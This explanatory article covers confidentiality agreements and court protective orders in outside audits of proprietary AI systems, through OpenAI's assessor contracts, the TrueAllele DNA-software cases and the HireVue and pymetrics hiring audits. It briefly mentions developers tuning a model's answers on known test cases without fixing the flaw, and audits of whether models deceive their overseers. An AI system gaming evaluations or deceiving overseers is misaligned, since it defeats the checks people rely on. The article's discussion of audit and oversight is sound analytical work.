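# Non-disclosure agreements in outside audits of proprietary AI systems

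## How a confidentiality agreement lets an outsider audit an AI system

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract in which someone who receives information promises not to reveal it or use it for other purposes. Businesses sign NDAs with suppliers, investors and job candidates. AI developers, the companies that build and own AI systems, also sign them with auditors. Auditors are outside people or organisations that examine an AI system whose workings the developer keeps secret.

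Brundage et al. (2026) write that AI systems get less rigorous scrutiny from third parties than consumer products or corporate financial statements do. Secrecy is part of the reason. An auditor may need to see a lender's scoring formula, the data behind a hiring tool or the internals of a language model, and much of that is worth money to the developer only while competitors lack it. Publishing it would let rivals copy it, but showing it to no one would leave the public to take the developer's word that the system is fair or safe. An NDA lets a few people examine the material, report what the agreement allows and keep the rest confidential. The audit's value to everyone else therefore depends on the terms, which determine what the auditor can see, what stays out of the published report and who must keep the information confidential.

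A developer's training methods can be a trade secret, which is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Requiring an auditor to sign an NDA is one of those steps. A developer that showed an auditor its training methods without one would weaken any later claim that they were secret, so even a developer with nothing to hide from the auditor has a reason to require an NDA.

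### What the auditor can see

How much secret information an audit needs depends on the question. A researcher checking whether a system discriminates unlawfully may need only its inputs and outputs, while someone judging what a malicious user could do with an advanced model may need far more, according to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024). The usual terms for these differences come from software testing, and Casper, Ezell and colleagues adapted them to AI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024).

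With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, give a hypothetical example. A regional insurer advertises "the fairest rates possible" from its proprietary AI, and customers complain. An auditor submits a batch of test applications and finds that people in certain parts of town consistently get higher quotes. The test shows that the gap exists, but nobody outside the insurer knows its cause. Anyone can run this kind of test on a public product without signing an NDA, though the product's terms of service may restrict it. To test an unreleased model, the auditor has to ask the developer for access.

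White-box access lets the auditor examine the system's internals as well. These include a model's weights, which are the numbers it acquires in training and that determine its outputs, or the code of a more conventional program. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a language model's tendency to flatter its users' opinions. Suppose the auditor worries that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. With black-box access, the auditor can only try many conversations and look for a slant. With white-box access, the auditor can train a small classifier to predict from the model's internal activity which users revealed themselves as conservative and which as liberal. If the classifier can't do it, the model probably isn't tracking the difference, and that is much better evidence than any number of transcripts that show no slant. Black-box tests can show that a failure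 exists, but no finite number of them can rule one out without further assumptions. A developer that knows the tests in advance can also adjust the model's answers on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

Outside-the-box access covers information about the system, such as training data, documents and internal test results. The auditor in Farley and Lansang's story uses this access to find the cause of the price gap. The insurer's model relied on outdated data from years when the disadvantaged neighbourhoods had unusually many young drivers and so more reported accidents. Casper and colleagues cite real findings of the same type, in which researchers searched widely used training datasets and found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Outsiders cannot search a developer's private dataset in this way unless the developer agrees.

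Developers have not always accepted that auditors need this much access. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, Google asserted that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. When they wrote, publicly known voluntary audits gave outsiders black-box access and a few documents. The leading companies have since given outsiders deeper access, which comes with a contract. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company had given some outside testers early versions of its models, versions with fewer safeguards, and access to the chain of thought (the reasoning text a model produces before it answers).

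### The clauses of an audit NDA

The same OpenAI post includes excerpts from the agreements that its outside testers (OpenAI calls them third-party assessors) sign before they examine unreleased models. These excerpts are useful because most discussions of audit NDAs don't include any actual wording. Below, a "narrow" clause is one that restricts the auditor about as much as protecting a secret requires, and a "broad" clause is one that restricts the auditor more than that.

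The rest of the contract depends on what counts as confidential. A narrow definition lists specific items, such as the weights, the training methods and documents the developer has marked as confidential. OpenAI's definition covers "any information, materials or knowledge regarding OpenAI and its business" that the assessor receives or comes across in the work. It also covers the terms of the agreement and the assessor's own work product, so a score the assessor computes with a test it designed is OpenAI's confidential information as soon as it exists. An auditor under such a clause needs permission to publish its own results and cannot tell readers what it agreed to. OpenAI does grant exceptions to the second restriction. Apollo Research, a testing organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, reports in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that OpenAI agreed to let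 it explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency" rights.

A permitted-use clause governs what the auditor may do with the information privately. A narrow clause forbids the obvious abuse, which is building a competing product. OpenAI's confidentiality excerpt is broader and forbids any use, commercial or not, "other than to perform Services for OpenAI". A separate excerpt softens this by letting assessors use their own work product for research, teaching and academic publication, on conditions that include the use being non-commercial. The broad wording can keep an auditor from applying what it learns in one audit to later ones. For example, if it learns that a popular test misses a certain kind of failure, it would be unwise to use that knowledge to design a better test for its next client. The exception doesn't help a firm that sells audits,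 because its work is commercial.

The agreement also sets out who may see the material. A narrow clause allows the auditor's staff, its lawyers and any outside specialists who accept the same terms, while a broad one allows only people the developer has approved by name. Some screening is reasonable, since a careless or dishonest researcher could expose trade secrets or the controls that prevent misuse, and NTIA recommended vetting researchers before they reach sensitive components. But an auditor who finds something odd in a model's knowledge of virology has to guess what it means if the agreement doesn't let a virologist see it. A developer that can reject individuals can also keep out the people most likely to find fault, whatever reason it gives.

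Every competent NDA excludes information that was never the other side's secret. The standard exclusions cover information that is public, that the recipient already had, that a third party rightfully supplied, or that the recipient developed independently. OpenAI's excerpts contain two lists of exclusions, evidently from differently worded agreements, and only one includes independent development. The omission matters most to organisations that specialise in building tests, because they will eventually build one that resembles something they saw inside a developer. Without that exclusion, they cannot easily rebut a claim that they used confidential information. Even with it, the recipient must document the independent work and show that the people who did it had no access to the secret, which a two-person audit team cannot easily do.

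Publication review is the developer's right to read an audit report before release and ask for changes. It is probably the clause that matters most to the public. A narrow version appears in the published principles of SecureBio, an organisation that tests whether AI models could help someone make biological weapons. Developers see its reports in advance and may point out confidential business information to be removed before publication. They may not have information removed to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings, and SecureBio states whether any removal materially affects its conclusions. The version in OpenAI's excerpts is much broader, requiring assessors to submit their work for review and get written approval before any publication. OpenAI says the purpose is to protect confidentiality and ensure factual accuracy, and it points to several reports that assessors published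 after such a review. However, the quoted wording does not limit refusals to those grounds or set a deadline.

Those excerpts also make the outputs of a "Non-Public Model" confidential. The term includes any version or snapshot that the public does not have on the proposed publication date. Launching a model therefore lifts this restriction only for findings about the launched version. Assessors who work before a launch often test an earlier version, and those findings stay confidential unless OpenAI agrees otherwise.

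Auditors have negotiated terms between these extremes. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026), from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, describes an agreement in which Transluce keeps editorial control, OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Without that last right, a reader cannot tell a report with no bad findings from one whose bad findings the developer removed. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, opens with a statement that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

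In one of OpenAI's excerpts, the confidentiality obligation ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which the recipient must protect for as long as they remain trade secrets. That term is moderate, since many NDAs set no end date, but two years is a long time in AI, and the system may well be out of use before the auditor can speak freely about it. After the two years, the auditor must also judge which information it remembers is still a trade secret, and it breaches the contract if it discloses one by mistake.

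OpenAI's excerpts include no terms on returning or destroying material, but such terms are common in NDAs. A narrow clause requires the auditor to return or delete the developer's files but lets it keep its own notes, its test scripts and a sealed copy of the evidence behind its report. A broad clause requires it to destroy everything derived from confidential information, which can mean the whole record of the audit if that term is defined broadly. The auditor then has no evidence to cite if the developer later disputes a finding, and it cannot easily correct its own mistakes. SecureBio, for example, promises to publish errata when it discovers errors, which would be hard to do without its records.

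The excerpts also don't specify remedies for a breach. Under a narrow clause, the developer has to prove its losses in court or ask a judge to stop a particular disclosure. Broader contracts may set a large sum for each breach, or make the auditor cover all the developer's losses and legal fees without a cap. These broader terms can benefit the developer even if it never collects any money. Audit organisations are often small nonprofits, and a small nonprofit facing an unlimited claim from one of the richest companies in the world will leave out of its report anything its lawyers are unsure about.

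Lastly, an NDA can include exceptions for reports to authorities. OpenAI's excerpt permits disclosures that a law or court order requires, provided that the recipient makes diligent efforts to limit them, seeks confidential treatment, and allows the other side to take part in the proceeding. This covers an auditor who receives a subpoena, but not one who finds something dangerous and wants to report it to a regulator unprompted. A narrow NDA would let the auditor report a suspected crime or a serious danger to a public authority without asking or warning the developer first. Some whistleblower laws might protect such a report regardless of the contract, but under the broad wording the auditor would have to report first and risk a legal dispute with the developer over whether that protection applies.

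### How a contract differs from trade secret law

Developers often justify clauses like these as protection for trade secrets. Trade secret law already exists, but its scope is quite different from a contract's.

Under trade secret law, an owner who sues must show that the information was secret and valuable, and that someone misappropriated it, which roughly means obtaining it by improper means or passing it on in breach of a duty. As Cofone and Strandburg (2026) explain in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, the law still allows competitors to invent the same thing independently or to reverse-engineer it by taking a product apart and working out how it was made. The rationale is roughly that an innovation that cost a lot to develop will take rivals a long time to reproduce, so secrecy lasts about as long as the investment deserves.

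Two parties can agree by contract to treat almost anything as confidential, whether or not it is valuable, secret or flattering to the developer. They can also prohibit conduct that trade secret law allows. ChatGPT's users, for example, accept terms that prohibit many methods of reverse engineering, as Cofone and Strandburg report from work by the legal scholar Camilla Hrdy. Hrdy and Christopher Seaman have argued that confidentiality agreements can go so far beyond trade secrets that they work like a ban on joining a competitor. An embarrassing test score would be hard to protect as a trade secret, but it falls well within OpenAI's definition of confidential information.

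A contract is weaker than trade secret law in one respect, because it binds only the people who sign it. If an auditor's employee copies a file of model weights and takes it to a rival developer, the audited company can sue the auditor for breach of contract, but not the rival. It can still sue the rival under trade secret law if the rival knew or should have known where the file came from. If the employee instead gives a newspaper an unflattering safety result that is not a trade secret, the company may have a contract claim against the auditor, but it usually has little claim against the newspaper under either body of law. A developer therefore has good legal protection for its weights with or without elaborate clauses. A broad NDA adds the most protection for information that trade secret law does not cover.

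Governments are largely outside both arrangements. Cofone and Strandburg point out that when a law compels a company to disclose something, the disclosure is never a trade secret violation, because nobody has misappropriated anything. In their view, the only serious question about such a law is whether it would discourage useful innovation.

### Whom secrecy serves

Cofone and Strandburg, both law professors, also make the fullest argument for giving outsiders access under an NDA, and much of the argument that such access is not enough. They write about systems that make or shape decisions about people in areas such as hiring, lending, housing and criminal justice.

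Cofone and Strandburg start by observing that somebody has to decide what to disclose, when, to whom and on what legal basis, and that the answers can differ for each piece of information. Audiences also differ in how they use what they learn. Loan applicants might game the system, which Cofone and Strandburg define as making themselves look more eligible than they are. Applicants might also correct an error or become better borrowers, neither of which is gaming. Competitors might copy the design without paying for the research, or might improve on it. The general public can judge whether the system works. An NDA separates these audiences, as does a protective order, the equivalent that a court imposes on people who see secret evidence in a lawsuit. Under either one, a trusted expert can look at the code or the training data on the public's behalf, while applicants and competitors learn nothing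 they could exploit.

Cofone and Strandburg argue against letting the developer decide who may inspect its system. They draw on the principal-agent problem from economics, which arises when one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose effort and choices it cannot properly observe. A government department that scores benefit claims is clearly an agent of the public. Cofone and Strandburg apply the same idea to private companies that make decisions about jobs, homes, schooling and credit, because anti-discrimination and consumer law give those companies duties toward the public, and because the public sees their decisions but not how they made them. Some readers will resist calling a private lender the public's agent, and Cofone and Strandburg concede that the proper scope of such duties is contentious. But their argument seems to need only the weaker point that the company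 knows much more than the people it affects and does not bear the full consequences of its mistakes.

From there, the developer's incentives go wrong at two stages. At the design stage, it can save money on accuracy where nobody will notice, or concentrate on the errors most likely to attract blame. Amazon once trained a tool to screen CVs on its own past hiring data, and the tool put women at a disadvantage. Cofone and Strandburg argue that automation had moved human discretion into a design choice that applicants could not see, rather than removing it. At the disclosure stage, openness exposes the developer to harms such as lawsuits, bad press and competition, while the benefits go mostly to other people. So even a developer acting in good faith will tend to exaggerate both the danger that people will game the system and the value of its trade secrets.

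They add that trade secrecy suits decision systems poorly. A competitor can buy a machine and take it apart, but a credit model's output consists of separate decisions about thousands of strangers. Often only the lender can tell which decisions were mistakes, and the lender may also be the only one with the data. Reverse engineering and independent invention therefore become close to impossible, even when the model was cheap to build, and the secret lasts longer than is needed to reward the investment. If a government agency commissioned the system, the contract has usually already paid for the research.

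Cofone and Strandburg's argument implies a presumption that NDAs should not cover two kinds of information: how a system's decisions fall across social groups, and its error profile, meaning how often it wrongly accepts or rejects people in each group. They hold that neither raises a legitimate worry about gaming or trade secrets, and they would make both public by default. If the figures look bad, the company would have to justify them or disclose more, and a company that cannot produce any figures would fail a minimum standard. On this view, a clause that makes every audit result confidential protects far too much. It is less clear how well this approach applies to general-purpose models. Cofone and Strandburg say that their framework covers generative systems, but "wrongly rejected applicants" has no obvious counterpart when an audit examines whether a model deceives its overseers.

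They are also wary of the auditors, because an auditor acting for the public has its own interests and the public can observe its diligence no better than a developer's. They advise paying attention to how auditors get their funding. OpenAI offers payment to all its assessors, never contingent on results, and says that some decline it. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. An auditor that refuses payment may still want to be invited back. Transluce intends to return in early 2027 for a more complete assessment with broader and deeper access, and it still has to settle the details with OpenAI. Financial auditing has had longer to deal with this problem. US law imposes independence rules on company auditors, and an oversight board holds them to common standards. An AI auditor's independence rests largely on its own policies and the contract it negotiated.

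For these reasons Cofone and Strandburg call public disclosure the "gold standard" and treat auditors under NDA as second-best, for details that would do real damage if published. Even then, they mostly want experts in addition to public disclosure, because ordinary readers need someone to interpret redacted source code. Their preference is harder to apply when the finding itself is dangerous. SecureBio withholds material that could help someone build a biological weapon, whether or not any developer considers it secret, and publishing that material would be unwise even if the developer's motives were suspect.

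## Secret scoring and forensic software examined under court orders

A developer that dislikes an auditor's terms can decline the audit. In a lawsuit it may lose that choice, because a judge can order it to disclose evidence and decide who may read the evidence and what they may do with it. Judges usually set these limits in a protective order. In criminal cases, according to the American College of Trial Lawyers' *Protective Orders Governing Discovery* (2025), such orders assure prosecutors and courts that trade secrets will stay secret. They also save time, since prosecutors need not black out sensitive passages in every document before handing it over. Alternatively, a judge can read the disputed material in private without showing it to the other side (in camera review). Courts have ruled in detail on protective orders in a New Jersey murder prosecution and on private review in a Vienna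 dispute over a ten-euro phone contract.

### The source code of TrueAllele

The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) concerns a shooting in Jersey City on the night of 16 April 2017. Two police officers saw two men fire handguns into a group, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They arrested Pickett and another man nearby and found two guns and a ski mask. Ordinary DNA analysis linked Pickett to the mask, but the samples from the guns were too poor for that method. The state sent the data to Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company, whose program TrueAllele linked Pickett to one of the guns.

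TrueAllele analyses samples that contain very little DNA or DNA from several people. In such samples, genetic fragments overlap, some go missing, and contamination adds stray ones. The program uses statistical simulation to compute a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are if the suspect contributed to the sample with how probable they are if an unrelated person did. A ratio of 1,000 means the data are a thousand times more probable if the suspect contributed. The ratio depends on modelling assumptions in the program's code, so nobody can check it against a true value the way a laboratory can check a breathalyser's reading against a blood test.

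New Jersey's courts had not yet accepted TrueAllele, so the prosecutors asked for a Frye hearing, at which a judge decides whether the relevant scientists generally accept a method before a jury hears about it. Their expert was Mark Perlin, who co-founded Cybergenetics and wrote the code. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the source code, which is white-box access, and the records of its development and testing, which are a form of outside-the-box access.

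Cybergenetics offered to show the code under an NDA. Only an expert working for Pickett could read it, at a time and place the company chose, while a company representative watched and a camera recorded. The expert would use a stand-alone computer that accepted no storage devices, could bring no phone or tablet, and could take only handwritten notes, which the company would collect afterwards. The expert could not be someone who developed competing software or had a commercial, research or employment interest in it. An expert who broke the agreement would be responsible for all legal and financial consequences, including an automatic fine of $1 million.

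In later negotiations, the state insisted on the $1 million and wanted it to apply even to negligent mishandling. It also wanted the defence to accept the jurisdiction of Pennsylvania, Cybergenetics' home state, and to buy $3 million of liability insurance.

Some of this was reasonable, and the defence's own draft also excluded people who developed competing products or had a commercial or employment stake in them. But the company's version also excluded people with a research interest in them, which could rule out many of the academics who understand this kind of software best.

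The defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, was a systems engineer who had already reviewed two similar programs. He objected mainly that he could look at the code but not compile or run it, so he could not test what it did. The agreement also barred him from emailing specialists in biology or statistics about his findings, and handwritten notes would be a poor record of an inspection. He doubted that any expert would accept automatic liability for a breach.

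Perlin gave the best argument against the company's terms, apparently without meaning to. He told the court that TrueAllele had about 170,000 lines of dense mathematical code and that someone reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to read it all. If so, an expert working with pen and paper could not usefully review it.

The defence proposed a protective order instead. Adams would still use a stand-alone computer supplied by Cybergenetics, but he could run the software he needed and copy relevant lines of code into his report. Everyone would keep the material confidential, use it only for Pickett's defence and file it with the court under seal. The state accepted a court order in place of an NDA and stopped demanding the expert's notes, inspection fees and the attendance of the company's lawyers. The two sides could not agree on the automatic damages or on how the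 inspection would work. In June 2020 the trial judge refused the defence's request, observing that the state was willing to let the expert come to the prosecutor's office and take notes.

### Why the appeal court ordered access

In February 2021 the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that decision. It held that when the state relies on new software of this type, a defendant who shows a particularised need may have the source code and related development records under a protective order. A company or prosecutor who wants to withhold the material must first show that it is a trade secret or otherwise confidential. The defendant must then justify the request. The judge considers whether the request has a rational basis, including any expert evidence supporting it, and how specific it is. The judge also considers how a protective order could protect the company and anything unusual about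 the case.

The state had cited 36 validation studies, in which Cybergenetics, crime laboratories or both had tested TrueAllele on DNA samples. Only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin had written six of those and advised on the seventh. None of the studies checked whether the code correctly carried out the published method. Eighteen courts had already refused to order independent review of the code, but the judges found that those courts had relied largely on Perlin's testimony, the same studies and one another's decisions.

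The court had a strong reason to examine the software's code because of problems found in another program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST). New York City's medical examiner had used FST in thousands of prosecutions, and it too had passed validation studies. After a federal judge ordered the office to produce the code, reviewers found that FST sometimes dropped genetic locations from the calculation without notifying the user, which tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt. The program did not follow the method its makers had described in sworn testimony and in print, and the office stopped using it.

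The court's other example, a TrueAllele competitor called STRmix, was weaker. The judges wrote that independent code review had uncovered false results in sixty cases, but later in the opinion they accepted the state's point that testing had caught the errors first. STRmix (2021) replied within two weeks that the briefs before the court contained some incorrect information about its software. The FST episode shows that validation studies can miss a serious fault that code review finds, but as the court acknowledged, it doesn't show that TrueAllele has one.

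The judges left the exact wording of Pickett's protective order to the trial judge but gave some pointed advice. They knew of no source code order with terms as rigid as Cybergenetics', particularly on automatic damages. The Northern California federal court's model order for patent cases, some of which involve very large sums, sets no payment for a breach and lets experts print portions of the code. The judges also doubted that handwritten notes were practical, because modern code isn't meant to be written out by hand.

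On 16 February 2021, prosecutors asked the court to reconsider its ruling, arguing that it had relied on incorrect information and overlooked good evidence, according to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration in New Jersey TrueAllele source code* (2021). The legal test has lasted, however, and the state's highest court has since made clear how much a defendant must do to meet it.

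That case, the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026), involved facial recognition. Police investigating a murder had searched a database with a photograph from an Instagram profile, and one search listed Miles eighth among ten possible matches. The trial judge ordered the state to hand over thirteen items, including the source code, because an appeal court had ordered the same thirteen in an earlier robbery case, *State v. Arteaga*. Justice Fasciale, who had also written the Pickett opinion, wrote for a unanimous court that reusing the list this way was too mechanical. The court required the state to identify the software and its operator, provide basic performance data and disclose how it used the results. The state did not yet have to produce the source code, since nobody had explained why Miles needed it and his own lawyer had told the justices, "I don't know how helpful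 it will be in my case."

Miles can ask again once he knows more. Pickett's lawyers, by contrast, had a 24-page declaration from an engineer who had reviewed similar programs. A defendant who cannot find or pay for such an expert will struggle to show a particularised need, so the court may never consider what a protective order should contain.

### Whether trade secrets deserve a privilege in criminal cases

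A privilege is a rule that lets someone withhold relevant evidence, as a lawyer may withhold a client's confidences. Some courts have allowed software vendors a privilege for trade secrets. In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets*, Wexler argued that criminal courts should not recognise one. In Wexler's account, the privilege lacks the history that courts assume, harms defendants and is unnecessary to protect the vendor. It also gives vendors more protection than trade secret law does, since testing the evidence is not misappropriation. A protective order can address the remaining risk that the defence's expert leaks the code or uses it in a rival product.

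The usual practice in civil cases supports Wexler. Courts in patent suits let each party's experts read the other's code under protective orders, even though the parties are often direct competitors with a strong reason to exploit it. A public defender is much less likely to misuse the code. Samuelson (2017), in *Questioning Trade Secret Privileges in Criminal Cases*, added that judges created the privilege in most US states and can therefore correct the mistake themselves. New Jersey created the privilege by statute, but the statute does not apply where secrecy would conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice.

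Vendors reply that disclosure could reduce their revenue or let someone steal their software. The ABA Journal's *Trade secret privilege is bad for criminal justice* reports this argument but notes that secrecy can also hide a poor product. Perlin said that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and that a stolen copy of the code would be valuable to them. He also considered the code unnecessary because Cybergenetics had published its method and let people test the program online. New Jersey's Attorney General defended the company's conditions, saying that an order "that offers no protections is not adequate in a competitive market". Courts in New York, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Washington had refused defendants access to forensic source code on trade secret grounds.

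The vendors are right that punishing a leak does not make the code secret again. They also have some reason to worry about specialists such as Adams, who may read several rival companies' code over a career and cannot forget it all between cases. Those concerns justify choosing experts carefully and limiting copies, which a court order can require. STRmix, the one competitor whose experience is on record, seems to have survived such access. An Illinois court ordered it to show its code to the defence under a protective order with no automatic fine. In March 2025 the New Jersey Superior Court (2025) refused to exclude DNA evidence from two versions of STRmix, so the product was evidently still in use. One vendor's survival can't rule out a costly leak elsewhere, but it is evidence against the claim that such access ruins a business.

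### A credit score and the right to an explanation

In the European case, a mobile phone company refused to give a customer, whom the court calls CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell her how the system had reached its result. Dun & Bradstreet challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her anything more.

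The company lost in 2019, when a federal court found that it had not given CK enough information to understand her score. She asked the City of Vienna to enforce the judgment, but the city declined, saying the company had done enough, although the company had provided nothing new since the ruling. CK sued again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what she needed. The expert listed her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the system assigned her for each factor and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same calculation had produced over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's answer.

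The Vienna court had good reason to want information it could check. The scoring company had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it showed her indicated very good credit. Yet the phone company had received an assessment that she could not be trusted to pay €10 a month. CK could not tell from the scoring company's explanation alone which account was true.

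The Vienna judges referred the case to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union. Its judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), interpreted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice held that this is a genuine right to an explanation. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough that the person can see which of their data it used and can contest the decision. Neither a complicated formula nor a list of every step in the calculation would meet that duty. The Vienna court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result, but the company would also have to explain why CK's actual assessment differed from the one it had shown her.

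This interpretation removes much of the apparent conflict with trade secrecy. A lender can usually tell someone, without revealing the formula, that a shorter history at their address lowered their score. If a company still believes the required information contains a trade secret or other people's personal data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

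Under this arrangement, the customer gets an explanation and an official can see the formula. Cofone and Strandburg similarly recommend disclosing different amounts to different audiences. EU law already requires data protection officials to keep what they learn confidential, during and after their time in office, so the company needs no NDA with them.

The drawback is that CK may have to trust an official's reading of material that she and her lawyers never see. Pickett's lawyers were to have their own expert look for faults. A judge who reads a scoring formula in private has no opposing expert present and may not know what to look for, though a court can appoint its own expert, as the Vienna court did. In lawsuits over stolen secrets, EU trade secret law guarantees access for at least one person from each side and that side's lawyers. The credit ruling gives no similar guarantee. Mondaq's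 *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* also predicts questions about when and how companies should consult the authorities, and more work for the authorities.

### Protective orders and private NDAs

An auditor who wants access to a developer's system usually negotiates over the developer's draft, and the auditor's strongest alternative is to walk away. Cybergenetics' first offer was such a draft. With a protective order, each side can propose wording, and the judge chooses or writes the final terms. That gave Pickett's lawyers bargaining power even before they won. They had no money to offer the company, but the state needed the evidence and dropped several of the company's conditions in the hope of an agreement.

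A private NDA can also specify which courts hear disputes, and litigating in Cybergenetics' home courts would have been expensive for a New Jersey public defender. The judge who issues a protective order normally enforces it, already knows why the expert needed the code, and can change the terms later. This also matters to the public. The order that Pickett's lawyers proposed would have confined the material to his defence, so an expert who found a serious bug could not simply have warned other defendants. In the FST case, ProPublica, a news organisation, obtained a court order releasing the code. Under an NDA with no exception for serious bugs, only the developer could have agreed to release it.

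Cybergenetics wanted a fixed sum for any breach, even if it was accidental or caused the company no loss. Pickett's lawyers instead proposed civil and criminal sanctions for wilful violations, which could include contempt of court or the suspension of a lawyer's licence. A criminal charge may be a stronger deterrent than an unpayable debt for someone who would leak code on purpose. An expert who makes an honest mistake is much safer under the order, but a vendor could fairly complain that it offers less compensation for carelessness.

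A developer can refuse to sign an NDA for any reason, but once a court orders disclosure, refusal has consequences, although they may fall on someone else. The New Jersey order was addressed to the prosecution, and Cybergenetics was not a party to the case. If the company had withheld the code, the state would presumably have risked losing the TrueAllele evidence, because the judges thought nobody could realistically find the program reliable without examining its code. A voluntary audit can happen before anyone uses a system, but courts can apply this pressure only after a dispute has begun, when the system has already been used to accuse someone of murder or deny them a phone contract.

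A court's power is also limited to its jurisdiction. In *Arteaga*, the robbery case behind the thirteen-item list, the defendant won the right to details of the facial recognition search that had led police to him. Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024) reports that prosecutors then said they could not supply them, largely because the match had been made in another state. By then Arteaga had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial.

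## Two audits of hiring software and who could publish them

HireVue and pymetrics sold software that screens job applicants. In 2020, without a court order, both companies paid outside auditors to check their software for bias. HireVue hired a consultancy, and pymetrics hired a university team. The two audits differed greatly in how much the public could read.

Both audits used the four-fifths rule, a test that US regulators apply to hiring. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a screening tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. Dividing the lower rate by the higher one gives an impact ratio of 0.8, which just passes. Regulators generally treat a lower ratio as evidence that the tool harms the group with the lower rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the rule isn't the legal standard for discrimination and that the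 federal agency that applies it calls it "merely a rule of thumb".

### HireVue's conditions for readers

HireVue's customers included Walmart and Goldman Sachs, and critics said that its algorithms for scoring video interviews were biased, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021). HireVue hired ORCAA, a consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who had written a well-known book about the harm algorithms can do.

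ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of the software, ready-made assessments for early-career applicants. Applicants answered questions on a webcam and played psychometric games, and the software scored them on eight qualities such as adaptability and problem solving. The highest-ranked applicants went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewer considered the rest.

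ORCAA left out HireVue's custom assessments, which predict outcomes a particular client cares about, such as sales or length of service. It concluded that the software gave applicants the scores that trained reviewers or psychometric tests would have given them, but this doesn't establish that high scorers do the job well.

ORCAA describes its method as "an extended conversation". It asked HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical applicants how the system could fail, and then worked with HireVue on a list of fixes. The report describes HireVue's own bias tests but gives no impact ratio for any assessment. ORCAA also relied on HireVue to say which fixes were complete.

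The conversation did uncover a problem. The software set aside about 5% of videos for human scoring because they contained too little to score automatically, and this rate differed between ethnic groups. A key cause was very short answers, such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. HireVue closed the gap by scoring those answers by algorithm. The report doesn't give the scores those answers received, so it is unclear whether the change helped those applicants.

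HireVue (2021) announced the results on 12 January, quoting the audit as finding that "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues." ORCAA wrote "The assessments" where HireVue inserted its own name, and the sentence follows a warning that the findings apply only to the use ORCAA examined. HireVue told readers which assessment ORCAA had examined, but called it "a representative use case". ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to pick a difficult case, and wrote that it was "not necessarily common or representative" of the company's business.

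*ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live* (Appel, 2021) sent readers to HireVue to download the audit report. Before downloading it, one critic, whose article Low (2021) republished, had to agree not to share it in any way. The critic thought HireVue's announcement was misleading, partly because ORCAA had not examined the facial analysis and performance predictions that had drawn complaints. But the critic could not quote the passages of the report that would have supported this.

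HireVue had in effect put its readers under an NDA. The condition restricted the people most likely to correct the announcement, while HireVue could quote any sentence from the report. It is hard to see what trade secret this protected, since the report is eight pages long, contains no code, and was available to anyone who accepted the terms.

HireVue also announced that it was dropping facial analysis. News coverage such as Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) linked this to the audit, but ORCAA's report says the phase-out had begun before the audit.

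### The pymetrics contract

Applicants to employers that use pymetrics play twelve short games based on psychological studies. The employer's best current staff play them first, and pymetrics trains a model to pick out applicants who play in similar ways. The company said it never released a model that failed the four-fifths rule. In the summer of 2020, a team from Northeastern University led by the computer scientist Christo Wilson checked that claim.

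Wilson has published the contract, the budget and the final report in *Algorithm Audits*, so outsiders can check the terms. Under Northeastern University's *University-Industry Sponsored Research Agreement*, pymetrics paid the university $104,465 in three instalments. The last instalment was due within thirty days of the end of the research, and the final report within sixty. This schedule did not guarantee that the university would be paid before it delivered the findings, but *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, states that it was.

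The researchers had both white-box and outside-the-box access. They received internal manuals, source code and eight notebooks, the files in which pymetrics' data scientists build models. One notebook was blank, six came from recent client projects, and the last came with the data behind a finished model. The team worked on a virtual machine that pymetrics set up to prevent leaks of code and data, and the contract required them to delete the data within 24 hours of the project's end.

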